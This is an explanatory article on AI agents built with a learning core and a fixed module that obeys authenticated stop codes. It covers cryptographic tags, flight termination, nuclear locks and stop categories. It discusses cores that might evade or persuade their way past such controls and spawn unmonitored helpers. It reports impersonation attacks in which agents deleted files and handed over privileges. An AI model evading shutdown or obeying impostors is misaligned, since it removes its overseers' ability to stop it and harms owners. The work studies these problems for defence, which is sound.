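# AI designs that pair a learning core with a fixed control module the AI cannot modify

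## What is the design, and where does the idea come from?

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, taking it and observing the result. Examples include a robot that fetches crates and a program that books flights. Most agents built today learn their behaviour from data instead of having it written line by line, so programmers can't predict what an agent will do in every situation. Its owners will therefore want a way to stop it that works however the training turned out.

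One proposal is to build the agent in two parts, a learning core and a fixed control module. The core learns, reasons and proposes actions, with no limits on what it may consider. The module is smaller and simpler, and its manufacturer sets its behaviour once. From then on, it accepts a handful of secured codes, which it obeys only after checking that an authorised person sent them. Each code triggers one set action, such as suspending the motors or halting the whole system. If the design works as intended, the core can neither rewrite the module nor bypass it.

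Much of this design is familiar to engineers. Factories have emergency stop buttons, and industrial plants have for decades put simple controllers between a control computer and the machinery it runs, as Sudhakar notes in *Amygdalic Decision Architecture for Embedded AI Systems* (2026). The new element is the learning core, which may one day be capable enough to work out what the control module is for and plan around it.

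### A warehouse robot with four codes

In a robot that moves crates around a warehouse, the learning core recognises the crates, plans routes among people and forklifts, and improves with practice. The robot's wheels and lifting arm are actuators, which are anything through which a system affects the world. A software agent's actuators might include a tool that sends payments.

The fixed module sits on its own circuit board between the core and the motors. When the core sends a command to turn the left wheel, the module receives it and normally passes it on unchanged. If every command to every actuator must go through the module, the system has what security engineers call complete mediation. The module also has its own receiver, so a code from the shift supervisor can reach it without going through the core. The module's program contains four codes and nothing about crates, routes or people.

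| Code | What the fixed module does | Motors | Learning core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Blocks the core's movement commands and keeps the wheels and arm where they are | Still, with power on | Running |
| Cut motor power | Disconnects the motors from the battery | Off | Running |
| Halt the core | Blocks the core's movement commands and stops the computer that runs the core | Still; power stays on unless already cut | Stopped |
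| Resume | Reconnects the motors and restarts the core if need be, then lets the core's commands through again | Under the core's control | Running |

Suppose the robot starts edging towards a ladder with a worker on it. The supervisor sends "hold position", and the module checks the code, then stops passing on movement commands and holds the motors still. The core may keep sending commands to the left wheel, but the robot stays still whether or not the core has detected the code or would itself have stopped.

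There are two codes for stopping the motors because a robot holding a heavy crate above its head should probably not go limp, while a technician about to reach into the arm wants the power off. Neither code stops the core from computing, and a running core can still send messages over the warehouse network, so a third code stops the core itself. The fourth code, "resume", hands control back to the core. The core must have no way of producing this effect itself, since it could then override the other three codes.

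The design is meant to let the core think anything while ensuring that people can always stop it. Leaving the core's thinking unrestricted is attractive because nobody has to filter its reasoning, limit its abilities or even understand it, and the owner can retrain the core or replace it with a better one without changing the module.

The design depends almost entirely on the second promise, and the word "always" in it holds only under several assumptions. The module must mediate every channel to the actuators, including maintenance ports. The core must be unable to alter the module or forge a code, and it must run only in the robot. Stopping the robot must leave it in a condition that harms nobody. Somebody must also notice the trouble in time and want to send the code. That willingness is easy to overlook, but if the robot has a loudspeaker, a core that is free to think anything may use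 it to persuade the supervisor to leave it running.

### Written rules and trained obedience

The best-known alternative comes from Isaac Asimov's fiction. In the 1940s he gave his robots Three Laws: a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. In the stories the laws are part of the robot's mind, so the robot has to interpret them, deciding what counts as harm and who counts as human. The MIT Press Reader's *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI* points out that dozens of Asimov's plots depend on contradictions among the laws, and that the number of possible contradictions rises sharply once there are more than three or four laws.

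A secured code avoids this because a command such as "Hold position" has no exceptions to weigh and no terms to interpret. A person has already made the judgement that a law would have left to the machine. The four codes do nothing until someone sends one, so a person has to be there, whereas Asimov's robots were supposed to refrain from harm even when nobody was watching.

In practice, developers mostly train the model itself to behave well instead. A language model refuses to help with a robbery because training adjusted its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until refusals became likely. A developer could train a robot's core to stop on command in the same way. But further training adjusts the same numbers and can gradually undo that behavior, even if no one intends it.

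Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how often this happens. They took eight chat models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests and trained them a little further on ordinary, harmless material: general instructions and answers, programming exercises, school mathematics, and medical questions. In 84 of the 138 resulting versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before this training, and with between 34% and 59% after light training on the general or programming material. Training on the mathematics problems left the same model's refusals intact. A manufacturer could not have identified the risky updates by checking whether the data looked harmful,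 because all of it looked harmless.

Cao and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical test to the internal states of each original model, froze it, and applied it to every new version. At the end of the request, the test could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. Just before the answer began, it separated them much less well, with the largest drop in the versions that had stopped refusing. The new versions therefore still held the information that a request was harmful, but the link from that information to a refusal had weakened.

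Damage of this kind may be reparable without new training. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals in the original model and write it back into the weights of the altered one. In one of their tests, on a medical version of Llama 2, this kind of edit cut the success rate of an automated attack from 31% to 4%. The result is encouraging, but the owner has to know that the habit of refusing has faded before anyone can restore it, and the restored habit is still stored in the weights.

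Both papers measured refusals of harmful requests, but neither tested whether a model still stops when told to. Applying their results to stopping is therefore an inference, though it seems reasonable, since training would install both behaviors as tendencies in the same set of numbers. The fixed module has no such numbers, so a month of retraining may change everything the warehouse robot's core does with its wheels without changing the response to "cut motor power".

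However, a core that has learned to stop well can set the crate down and warn the person underneath before it stops, which the module cannot do. The two-part design allows the core to be trained this way, and a sensible manufacturer would both train the core and include the module.

Such training aims to make an agent corrigible, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) define in *Corrigibility* as tolerating or assisting correction from outside. They list four minimum requirements. The agent must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not try to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the problem. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

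A fixed module provides one item on this list, shutdown, even if the core is not corrigible at all. It does little for the rest. A core with a flawless module could still mislead the supervisor about what it was doing, fail to report a broken receiver, or set up a helper program on another machine that has no module.

Soares and colleagues would go further and advise against relying on the module at all. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an agent smarter than its makers might find a way past limits that looked very solid to them. They would prefer an agent with no incentive to resist, but admit they do not know how to build one. They also grant that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. The dispute is therefore mainly about cores capable enough to treat the button as an obstacle, rather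 than present-day warehouse robots.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Louis Del Monte, a physicist who had led microelectronics development at IBM and Honeywell, wanted to build Asimov's laws into a machine's circuits. In his 2014 book, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, he proposed "Asimov chips", solid-state circuits that would filter the machine's actions. He told an interviewer in Faggella's *Hard-Wired AI* (2015), "we put it in hardware, not software". He was responding to a 2009 Swiss experiment, which Emerj's *Why We Must Hardwire AI* recounts. Robots searched for food and lit a lamp when they found some, so that others could share it. The researchers copied the programs of the most successful robots into the next generation, and by the 200th generation none of the robots lit its lamp. Del Monte concluded that behaviour written in software could change in ways its makers never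 wanted.

Hard-wiring deals with drift but not with problems in the content of the laws. An Asimov chip has to answer the question "will this action result in harm to a human being?" To do that reliably in a busy warehouse, it would need a model of the warehouse about as good as the core's, and it would then be neither small nor easy to check. Culpepper (2015), in *A Reader's Response to "Hard-Wired AI"*, objected within a day that Asimov had written the laws to show how such rules fail, and that nobody has a definition of ethics precise enough to program into a machine.

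That objection does not apply to the secured-code design, which contains no ethics. The design is still open to Culpepper's other objection, that switching off a superintelligence is a vain hope and that a flea has a better chance of running Apple. Culpepper offers only this analogy and does not explain how the switch would fail, but anyone who defends a fixed module for very capable systems should still answer the objection.

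*Eliminating an Unfriendly AI* (Wilkins, June 2015) comes much closer to the two-part design. Writing half in jest about the film *Ex Machina*, in which a humanoid robot outwits its maker, Wilkins proposed putting a "kill box" inside such a robot. The box is mainly hardware, and only an outside source can load a new program into it. Every command that the robot's mind sends to its body passes through the box (complete mediation), and so does everything the robot senses. Wilkins argued that Asimov's laws led to surprises because they were part of the robot's reasoning, and that a box outside the reasoning avoids this problem.

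The kill box has different triggers from the warehouse robot's module. They include leaving a five-mile radius, which a small circuit can check, but also any movement that would harm a human and any attempt to gain control of a weapon, which again require judgement. The box responds to every trigger by erasing the AI. It also relies on the robot not knowing that the box exists, and looking for information about the design is itself a trigger. Secured codes work even if the core reads the module's full specification, provided it cannot obtain the keys that make a code valid.

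Wilkins has something like a secured code, but while the warehouse robot runs until someone sends a code, Wilkins's robot dies if it doesn't receive one. At least once every 24 hours, it must see its owner's face and hear the owner speak a secret phrase, which a separate circuit compares with a copy that the robot's mind cannot read.

At about the same time, Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested dividing an AI's mind into separate parts. The post *Intelligence modules* reports the idea, which Drexler had not yet published. One clearly marked part would hold the AI's motivation, another its probability estimates, and others its models of the world and its grasp of language. People could then study or reuse each part separately. The fixed-module design requires only one division, between the core and everything it can affect.

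The post is still useful for its warning that a module may contain more than its label suggests. For instance, a language module might turn out to be a general intelligence with a motive to understand language. Drexler's main remedy was to require each module to be as short as possible for its purpose. This is difficult for a language module but easy for a device that matches four codes to four actions. The requirement is also a good reason to resist every later suggestion that the device should do something more sophisticated.

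More recent proposals include only parts of the design. The closest is probably Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), which is about machines far more intelligent than people. It calls for "watchdog" hardware, physically separate from a computer's main processor and operating system, and for components in every device in the world that would shut down a chosen AI, or all AIs, on receiving a signal. They argue that existing proofs that nobody can control a self-modifying AI assume the protection is in the AI's own code, and so do not cover protection in its surroundings. But they also assume an opponent that can steal any encryption key from ordinary devices, and they make unbreakable encryption a precondition of their scheme, which would also apply to any control module that relies on codes.

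Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, use codes for the opposite purpose, to permit actions. In their scheme, secure hardware inside robots, drones and computer chips checks a cryptographic signature or a mathematical proof before it allows an action. Without a code, the machine does nothing. This is safer when communication fails but much more demanding the rest of the time, because someone has to specify in advance what the machine may do.

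Sudhakar proposes a circuit, wired at manufacture, that lets an AI choose only from a fixed menu of actuator commands. The circuit takes its input from the AI's perception, with no code from a person. Nobody has built a prototype yet. For software agents, *Parallax* (2026) separates the process that reasons from the process that executes. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product with graded stops, the "Agent Kill Switch" from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials the agent needs.

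Nobody appears to have published the version with secured codes as a design in its own right, so anyone describing it has to piece it together from corrigibility research, safety engineering, computer security and recent work on agent architectures. It therefore has no standard list of codes, and the four in the table are only examples. More seriously, nobody has tested the complete design, so the evidence for and against it has to come from systems that share some of its parts.

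## How does the module turn a code into a stop?

Suppose a strap has wrapped around the warehouse robot's arm, and a technician wants the motors off before reaching in. The shift supervisor carries the operator's key, a small transmitter with a button for each of the four codes, and presses "cut motor power".

The key builds a message from three numbers: the robot (17), the command (2) and a counter that goes up by one with each press (now 4,182). It uses these and a secret number in its memory to calculate a tag, then transmits the three numbers and the tag by radio. The module's own receiver picks them up. If the robot number isn't 17, the module ignores the message. Otherwise it repeats the calculation with its own copy of the secret and compares the result with the tag it received. A match means the sender had the secret and nobody changed the message on the way.

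A genuine message can still be an old one. Somebody may have recorded it last week and be playing it back, and the recording has a perfectly good tag. The module therefore keeps the highest counter value it has accepted from this key and ignores any message that doesn't exceed it. The last one was 4,180, so 4,182 passes. (The supervisor's previous press got lost behind a steel rack, which does no harm, because the module accepts gaps.)

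Next the module looks up command 2 in its table and finds "open the motor relay". If the number were not in the table, the module would do nothing. The relay is a switch in the wire between the battery and the motors. A small current through a coil holds the relay's contacts together against a spring. The module cuts that current, the spring pulls the contacts apart, and the motors lose power. They would also lose power if the wire to the coil broke or the module stopped working.

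The module writes a log entry last, after acting, so that a full memory can't delay a stop. The entry records the time, the key, the command, the counter and whether the relay opened. It has to identify the sender as well as the command. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), an analysis of threats to cars that AI agents drive, explains that when a log doesn't bind each instruction to its origin, an attacker can insert actions that look untraceable or seem to come from someone else. The module should log rejected messages too, since a run of bad tags probably means someone is guessing.

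### Why a password is too weak

A four-digit password has 10,000 possible values. A device that sends 1,000 guesses a second tries them all in 10 seconds. At that speed, trying every six-digit password takes about 17 minutes, and trying every twelve-digit password takes about 32 years. A 64-bit tag has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A year of guessing at the same speed covers about 3.2 × 10^10 of them, so the chance of guessing the tag in that year is about 2 in a billion.

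So a long enough password would resist guessing, but every receiver in the warehouse can pick it up the first time the supervisor sends it, and the learning core probably has its own radio. Anyone who has heard the password for "resume" once can undo every later stop.

The sender and receiver share a secret key *k*, which never goes over the air. The sender transmits each message *m* with a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), called a message authentication code. The function MAC is public, but it is designed so that someone who has collected many messages with their tags, but lacks *k*, can do no better than guess the tag for a new message. If an attacker changes the command in a recorded message from 2 (cut power) to 4 ("resume"), the recorded tag therefore no longer matches the message.

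The module has to contain *k*, so a thief who opens a robot and reads out the key can command that robot. If the manufacturer put the same key into all 200 robots in the warehouse, the thief can command all of them. Giving each robot its own key limits the damage. A digital signature removes the problem by using two related keys. The supervisor's transmitter holds a private key for making signatures, while the module holds only a public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. A thief who reads the module's memory therefore can't use what's there to forge a command.

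A common type of signature is 64 bytes long, against 8 bytes for the tag, and the code that verifies it is longer and more intricate. This is a drawback because the module's main virtue is that its code is short enough to check. But signatures make the log better evidence of who sent a command. With a shared key, the module could have produced any tag in its own log, so the log can't prove to an outsider that the supervisor sent the command. A shared key is probably good enough for one robot and one supervisor, but signatures look worth the extra code for a fleet with several operators.

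The counter only lets the module reject messages older than the last one it accepted. If interference blocks a "resume" message and somebody records it, the recording stays valid. Played back an hour later, it could start the motors while the technician's hand is inside. The module should therefore apply a stricter check to "resume". It can transmit a random number and accept only a reply whose tag covers that number, so that no earlier recording works. This needs a working two-way link and takes longer, which is fine for a restart but bad for a stop. In general, the three stop codes should be easy to send and "resume" should be hard, because in this warehouse someone could lose an arm in a false restart, while a false stop usually delays work by a few minutes.

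### An agent that stopped for a stranger

Agents in use today often have no such check. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of who may lawfully halt an AI system and on what evidence, cites an agent that took instructions from a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) gives a first-hand account of testing how far outsiders could misuse agents on the chat platform Discord. A tester first switched to a false name in a channel where the agent had already refused their requests. The agent noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused again. The tester then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent had no record of the earlier exchange there, judged by the name and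 the tone of the conversation, and complied.

The agent could tell the owner from an impostor, and it did so once, but not every time, because the model might or might not run the check in a given conversation. A fixed module runs the same comparison on every message in every channel, and its result doesn't depend on the rest of the conversation.

Shapira and colleagues note that the owner could have written his permanent user number into the agent's standing instructions. They consider this only a partial fix, because it depends on Discord and many other settings have no such number. They conclude that any agent that relies on the identity a person presents, without cryptography or a second factor, is vulnerable to this kind of impersonation.

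In another of their tests, a researcher pressed the same agent to leave the server, and it agreed. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it answered the next person who addressed it. Its announcements were only output, since it had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing.

Perez treats the display-name case as the converse of the familiar worry that an AI will resist shutdown, and concludes that a stop needs clearly assigned authority and reliable authentication. The agent must also be unable to alter, disable or circumvent the controls. For software agents, Perez puts these controls in the conventional program around the model. When a model tries to send an email, it only outputs a request, and the program that holds the email account carries it out. Revoking the program's credentials stops the email whatever the model outputs.

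### Coded stops for rockets and aircraft

The systems in use that are most similar to the fixed module are the flight termination systems on rockets, missiles and uncrewed aircraft at American test ranges. A flight termination system is a receiver that ends the flight on a radio command when the vehicle is likely to leave the safe area.

For a long time the command was a sequence of tones. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which American test ranges share, still describes it. Two tones together arm the system, then a third replaces one of them and the system terminates the flight. The sequence isn't secret and doesn't have to identify the vehicle.

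On 29 March 1999 this cost the US Air Force a Global Hawk, a long-range reconnaissance drone worth $45 million. According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft received a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which lay outside the area where the drone's own test range coordinated radio frequencies. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that the drone rolled onto its back, shut down its engine, erased its classified data, set its flaps for a death spiral and crashed in the California desert. More than 100 miles away, a second team had been trying out the termination command for another Global Hawk test, and the aircraft could not distinguish that team's signal from its own team's. There was no attack, and the receiver worked as designed.

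*Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) lists this crash and a second unintended termination in 2001 among the reasons for an encrypted replacement. A study by the ranges had compared seven technical approaches, and the National Security Agency worked with the ranges on the security. The study's report, the Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study Phase I* (2002), includes outlines for a key specification and a key management plan, because encryption keys have to be made, loaded and guarded.

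The new message is very similar to the warehouse robot's. It has separate fields for the range, the transmitter, the vehicle and the command, plus a counter tied to the transmitter to prevent anyone from spoofing a command. A cipher called Triple DES protects the message. There are twelve commands, including "arm", "terminate", "test" and "command counter clear". The last is needed because counters get out of step and somebody must have an authorised way to reset them.

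In October 2007 the system destroyed a missile in flight in a planned demonstration. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) reports that by 2011 the system had supported about 80 operations without failing, half on the ground and half in the air. That is a good record, but 80 operations are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. Much of the confidence in such systems has to come from other evidence, such as an independent team's review of all the critical software before the ranges accepted it.

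The 2025 standard requires the encrypted receivers to produce their output within a thousandth of a second of receiving a complete command, and to misread no more than one message in 10,000. Like the tone receivers, they must ignore "terminate" unless "arm" came first. The warehouse robot probably shouldn't copy this two-step rule for stopping. A range officer can arm the system in advance, so the extra step need not delay termination, and it guards against a mistake that would destroy the vehicle. A supervisor who sees the robot heading for a ladder has time to press only one button. The two-step rule would suit "resume" much better.

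### What "fixed" can mean physically

A manufacturer can fix a module in several ways, and each of them closes off a different route of interference.

Read-only memory protects the program. In the strictest version, the chip factory builds the program into the pattern of the circuit, and no later command can alter it. But the module also needs some writable memory, because its counter and log have to change, and its designers have to make sure that nothing in that memory can ever run as a program.

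A separate processor protects the module from the core's computer. If the module were a program on that computer, a flaw in the operating system could expose both. With two chips connected by a few wires, the core can affect the module only through what it sends over those wires. But complete mediation, which the proofs about such systems rely on, requires the module to read input from the core constantly. A malformed wheel command that crashed the module could also disable "hold position".

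A relay with no data line from the core avoids even this. "Cut motor power" needs only a receiver, a code check and a switch, which the manufacturer can put on a separate circuit that the core's commands never enter. The core could then reach that circuit only by radio, where it would need a valid tag. "Hold position" can't be isolated in the same way, because something has to take over the motors and keep them still. It may therefore make sense to build the module as two circuits, with "cut motor power" on the better protected one.

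The remaining route of attack is physical tampering. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) lists physical access among the largest threats to robots, and gives the example of a repair shop that fits a new arm and secretly adds a back door to the camera. Tamper-resistant storage helps protect the keys. A secure chip can calculate tags internally without putting the key on its pins, and can erase the key when a sensor detects that someone has opened the case. These measures don't stop someone from bridging the relay's contacts with a wire, so the protected case has to enclose the relay as well.

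### The locks on nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons have worked on the last of these problems for decades. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These are locks that keep a weapon from detonating unless the correct code is entered. They were meant to stop allies who had physical custody of the weapons, or Soviet troops who might capture them, from using them. Much about the links is still secret. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) is the best public account. It draws on declassified papers and safety literature, and acknowledges that its description of the inner mechanism is partly guesswork.

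Like the warehouse module, the links respond to several codes, each with its own effect. Some codes arm different groups of weapons, while others disarm weapons, run tests or change the key. Recent codes have 6 or 12 digits. At 1,000 tries a second, a six-digit code could be guessed in minutes, but the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong tries. A table at the Nuclear Weapon Archive shows the change from simple four-digit switches to six-digit ones that lock after a limited number of attempts.

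A stop module should not copy the bomb's lockout. Refusing to work is the safe error for a bomb, but a lockout on stop codes would let anyone with a transmitter send a handful of wrong codes and leave the supervisor unable to stop the robot. Stop codes should rely on tags long enough to make guessing hopeless even with unlimited tries. The "resume" command can have a lockout, because refusing it only leaves the robot standing still.

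The more useful lesson is where to put the lock. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin explains that the link sits inside the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier, while the "use control system" on a missile sits outside the bomb. Someone who removed the bomb from the missile would leave the use control system behind but still face the link. Bellovin also infers that the link must interrupt a path that every weapon of its class needs in order to work, and that the link doesn't contain the vital secret, so taking a weapon apart doesn't reveal how to arm it. Bellovin advises computer engineers to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it". In the warehouse robot, that path is the wire from the battery to the motors.

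Bellovin distinguishes the link from another device in the same weapon, which checks for a particular 24-bit pattern before it allows a detonation. A single wrong bit makes the device lock up. The pattern isn't classified. It guards against accidents such as fires and electrical faults, which are extremely unlikely to generate it, so secrecy would add nothing. The Global Hawk crash shows the limits of such protection, because the stray signal was a well-formed command and requiring a longer public pattern would not have blocked it.

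The title of the mailing-list message refers to the launch code of American land-based missiles, which was eight zeros for a time. Bellovin isn't especially surprised, given how worried the Pentagon was that a faulty lock or procedure would keep the weapons from being used. The same thing could happen in a warehouse, where somebody will sooner or later tape the supervisor's key to the robot if false stops take up an hour of the shift's time each week.

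### Who may change the module?

A module that nobody can update can't be corrupted by an update, whether through theft, bribery or mistake. But any error in it is permanent unless someone visits every robot and replaces the circuit board. Ciphers also become outdated. The ranges had chosen Triple DES by 2002, and the US standards institute NIST stopped approving it for encrypting new data after 2023. A module with Triple DES in read-only memory couldn't switch to another cipher, whereas Tow and Arce mention that the receivers on the ranges can be reprogrammed in the field.

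The usual alternative is to let the module accept a new program if the manufacturer has signed it. The manufacturer can then fix errors in days instead of years. But anyone who steals its signing key can replace the modules in every robot it has sold with ones that ignore the supervisor. Colledanchise notes more generally that quick updates over a network are both a security measure and a way in for attackers, and suggests limiting how often they can happen.

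The case for making the program permanent seems strong for a module this small. Four codes and a table leave few places for errors, and the manufacturer can test them exhaustively. The keys still need to be replaceable, because transmitters get lost and supervisors leave. A sensible compromise would keep the program in read-only memory and allow an authenticated command to replace keys, as the nuclear links do. If the manufacturer insists on updating the program too, it can require a signature, a version number that only goes up (so that nobody can reinstall an old flaw), and a switch inside the case that a person has to hold down. The switch makes updating 200 robots tedious, but it also prevents a thief with the signing key from changing a robot's program without physical access to it.

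### Stopping on a signal and stopping on silence

In the design described so far, the robot runs until a stop code arrives. The module could instead let the robot run only while the module keeps receiving a permission signal, say every half second. If the signal is missing for too long, the module stops the motors. Trains have long used a version of this, the dead man's handle. The permission signal needs the same tag and counter as any other code, because otherwise someone could keep the robot running indefinitely by replaying a recorded signal.

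| Fault | Module that stops on a code | Module that stops on silence |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's transmitter dies | The robot keeps running and nobody can stop it by radio | The robot stops |
| Interference lasts a few seconds | No effect, unless someone needs a stop just then | A healthy robot stops |
| Someone jams the radio on purpose | The jammer blocks every stop | The jammer stops every robot in range |
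| Nobody is watching | The robot keeps running | The robot stops only if a person has to give the permission |

The last row is easy to get wrong. No supervisor will press a button every half second for a whole shift, so a program will end up sending the permission, and it will keep doing so while the robot drives into a rack. The signal can then be used to detect a failed link, but not to tell whether anyone is paying attention.

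Waiting for more lost messages before stopping the robot makes false stops rarer, but lets the robot travel further after a real failure. If the radio loses 1% of the permission messages at random, and the module stops the robot after two losses in a row, each robot will stop for no reason about 17 times a day. If the module waits for four in a row, each robot will do so about once in 580 days, which is still about one false stop every three days among 200 robots. Real losses come in clusters, as when the robot passes behind a steel rack, so false stops would be more frequent in practice. With a four-loss wait, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about three metres after the link fails before the module starts to stop it.

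The two methods have different weaknesses, and flight termination systems combine them. A receiver obeys commands, but it can also have a "fail-safe" mode that terminates the flight if the command link is lost for too long or the receiver's power drops. The Range Commanders Council bases the time allowed without a link on the vehicle's performance. When power drops, the encrypted receivers wait only 10 to 20 milliseconds, because a receiver without power can't terminate the flight.

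To limit false alarms, the standard lets designers link two redundant receivers. While both are in fail-safe mode, a receiver that loses the signal does nothing as long as the other still has it, and the flight ends only when both have detected a failure. The standard also forbids the fail-safe circuit from interfering with a commanded termination, so a deliberate command never has to wait for the two receivers to agree. The warehouse robot could use the same rule with receivers at opposite ends of its body, which would remove many of the false stops behind steel racks without slowing the supervisor's button.

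Stopping on silence also requires that the machine can stop wherever it is when the signal fails. A robot on a warehouse floor more or less can, but an aircraft can't. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* reports that the standards body RTCA has written separate procedures for civilian drones that lose their command link for an unacceptably long time.

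## What state should a stop leave the machine in?

Even an escalator can hurt people by stopping suddenly, because its riders keep moving. Perez describes how Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalators' emergency buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. For ordinary stops, the escalators had a "glide stop" that slowed the steps over a distance of up to 60 inches. The authority put up prominent signs pointing to the buttons only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

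A stationary escalator is in a safe state, meaning it can be left that way without harming anyone, but stopping it too fast is dangerous. For other machines, standing still may be dangerous. A stop action therefore has to specify both a final state and how to reach it, and these may need to differ between codes.

### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives the three types:

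- **Category 0:** remove the power immediately.
- **Category 1:** bring the machine to rest under control, then remove the power.
- **Category 2:** bring the machine to rest under control and leave the power on.

Manufacturers choose among them by assessing the risks of the particular machine, according to Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls.

A category 0 stop removes the robot's power but not its momentum. Suppose the warehouse robot is rolling at 1.5 metres per second when the relay opens, and friction alone slows it by 0.2 metres per second each second. It will roll another 5.6 metres. MiR's *Safety functions overview* describes a wheeled robot of this kind that combines a category 0 emergency stop with mechanical brakes applied by springs. If such brakes slowed the warehouse robot by 1.5 metres per second each second, it would stop within 75 centimetres.

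The running example's codes fit the categories as follows.

| Code | Stop category | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 2 | A fault in the motor electronics sets the robot moving again |
| Cut motor power | 0 | The robot coasts if it has no brakes, and drops anything it needs power to hold |
| Halt the core | None for the core's computer; 2 for the motors, unless their power is already off | The core's work stays half done |
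| Resume | Not a stop | The robot moves while someone is within its reach |

The first row poses a problem for the example. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's summary of the standard, explains that a category 2 stop must not serve as a shutdown in the event of danger, so "hold position" isn't an emergency stop. A supervisor who uses it to keep the robot away from an occupied ladder should send "cut motor power" as soon as the robot stops moving.

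Those two presses amount to a manual category 1 stop. A real robot should probably have a single code for it, since a frightened supervisor may forget the second press. When it received that code, the module would slow the wheels and lower the arm, then open the relay after, say, three seconds, even if the arm was still moving. The timer is essential because the controlled slowing is not safety-relevant in the category 1 stop that Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes, so an engineer should count only on the power going off at the end.

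### When cutting power does harm

A robot arm can hit something while it is stopping. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path as it slows. If the arm is reaching between two shelf posts, leaving the path could make it hit one.

Whether the machine drops its load when the power is cut depends on the gripper. A suction gripper needs its pump running, so if it loses power while holding a crate two metres up, the crate hits the floor at about 6 metres per second. A spring-closed clamp keeps its grip without power. Choosing the clamp makes "cut motor power" safer without adding anything to the module, and fixes that don't add to the module are usually better. But the clamp will also keep hold of a trapped hand, so people need a way to release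 it without power.

Brakes and clamps don't solve the problem for a two-legged robot, because a walking robot topples if its joints lock. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by an IEEE study group, Prather and Keller (2025) put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and warn that such a machine may trap a toddler or an elderly person when it falls. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* concludes that a category 0 stop on a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

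*Built for the Real World*, from Agility Robotics, recounts that the company added a safety controller outside the body of Digit, its humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. A loss of communication with that controller in effect triggered a stop, which made the robot fall. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, so that Digit could come to rest before losing power. The company didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, and has kept every robot it has deployed behind barriers.

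Agility wants its fifth-generation robot to work without barriers. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* that the company's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling looks like a sensible safe state, since a kneeling robot has less far to fall and is more likely to stay where it is once the motors are off.

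However, kneeling requires balance, so a controller has to keep adjusting the joints on the way down. If the learning core does that, the stop depends on the part it is meant to control. The module could signal the core to kneel and cut the power two seconds later, whether or not the machine had knelt. If the core did not respond, the machine would fall over, so people would still have to stay more than a body's length away. The alternative is to have a verified backup controller lower the machine, which makes the fixed part of the design considerably larger.

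A car at motorway speed raises the same difficulty. At 30 metres per second, firm braking of 5 metres per second each second takes six seconds and 90 metres to stop the car. If "cut power" also disables the steering, the car can't be steered over that distance. Even if it stops in a straight line, it is left standing in a lane where other cars are travelling at 30 metres per second. The safe state is to be stopped on the hard shoulder, which a module that only matches codes to actions can't find.

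Perez notes that the physics of braking determines how long a train takes to stop, and that no rule can shorten that time. Rules can only limit speed and spacing so that the train's braking is good enough. The same is true of robots and cars. A low enough speed limit near people may improve safety more than a better stop code, because it also helps when nobody sends the code in time.

### Standards for legged robots

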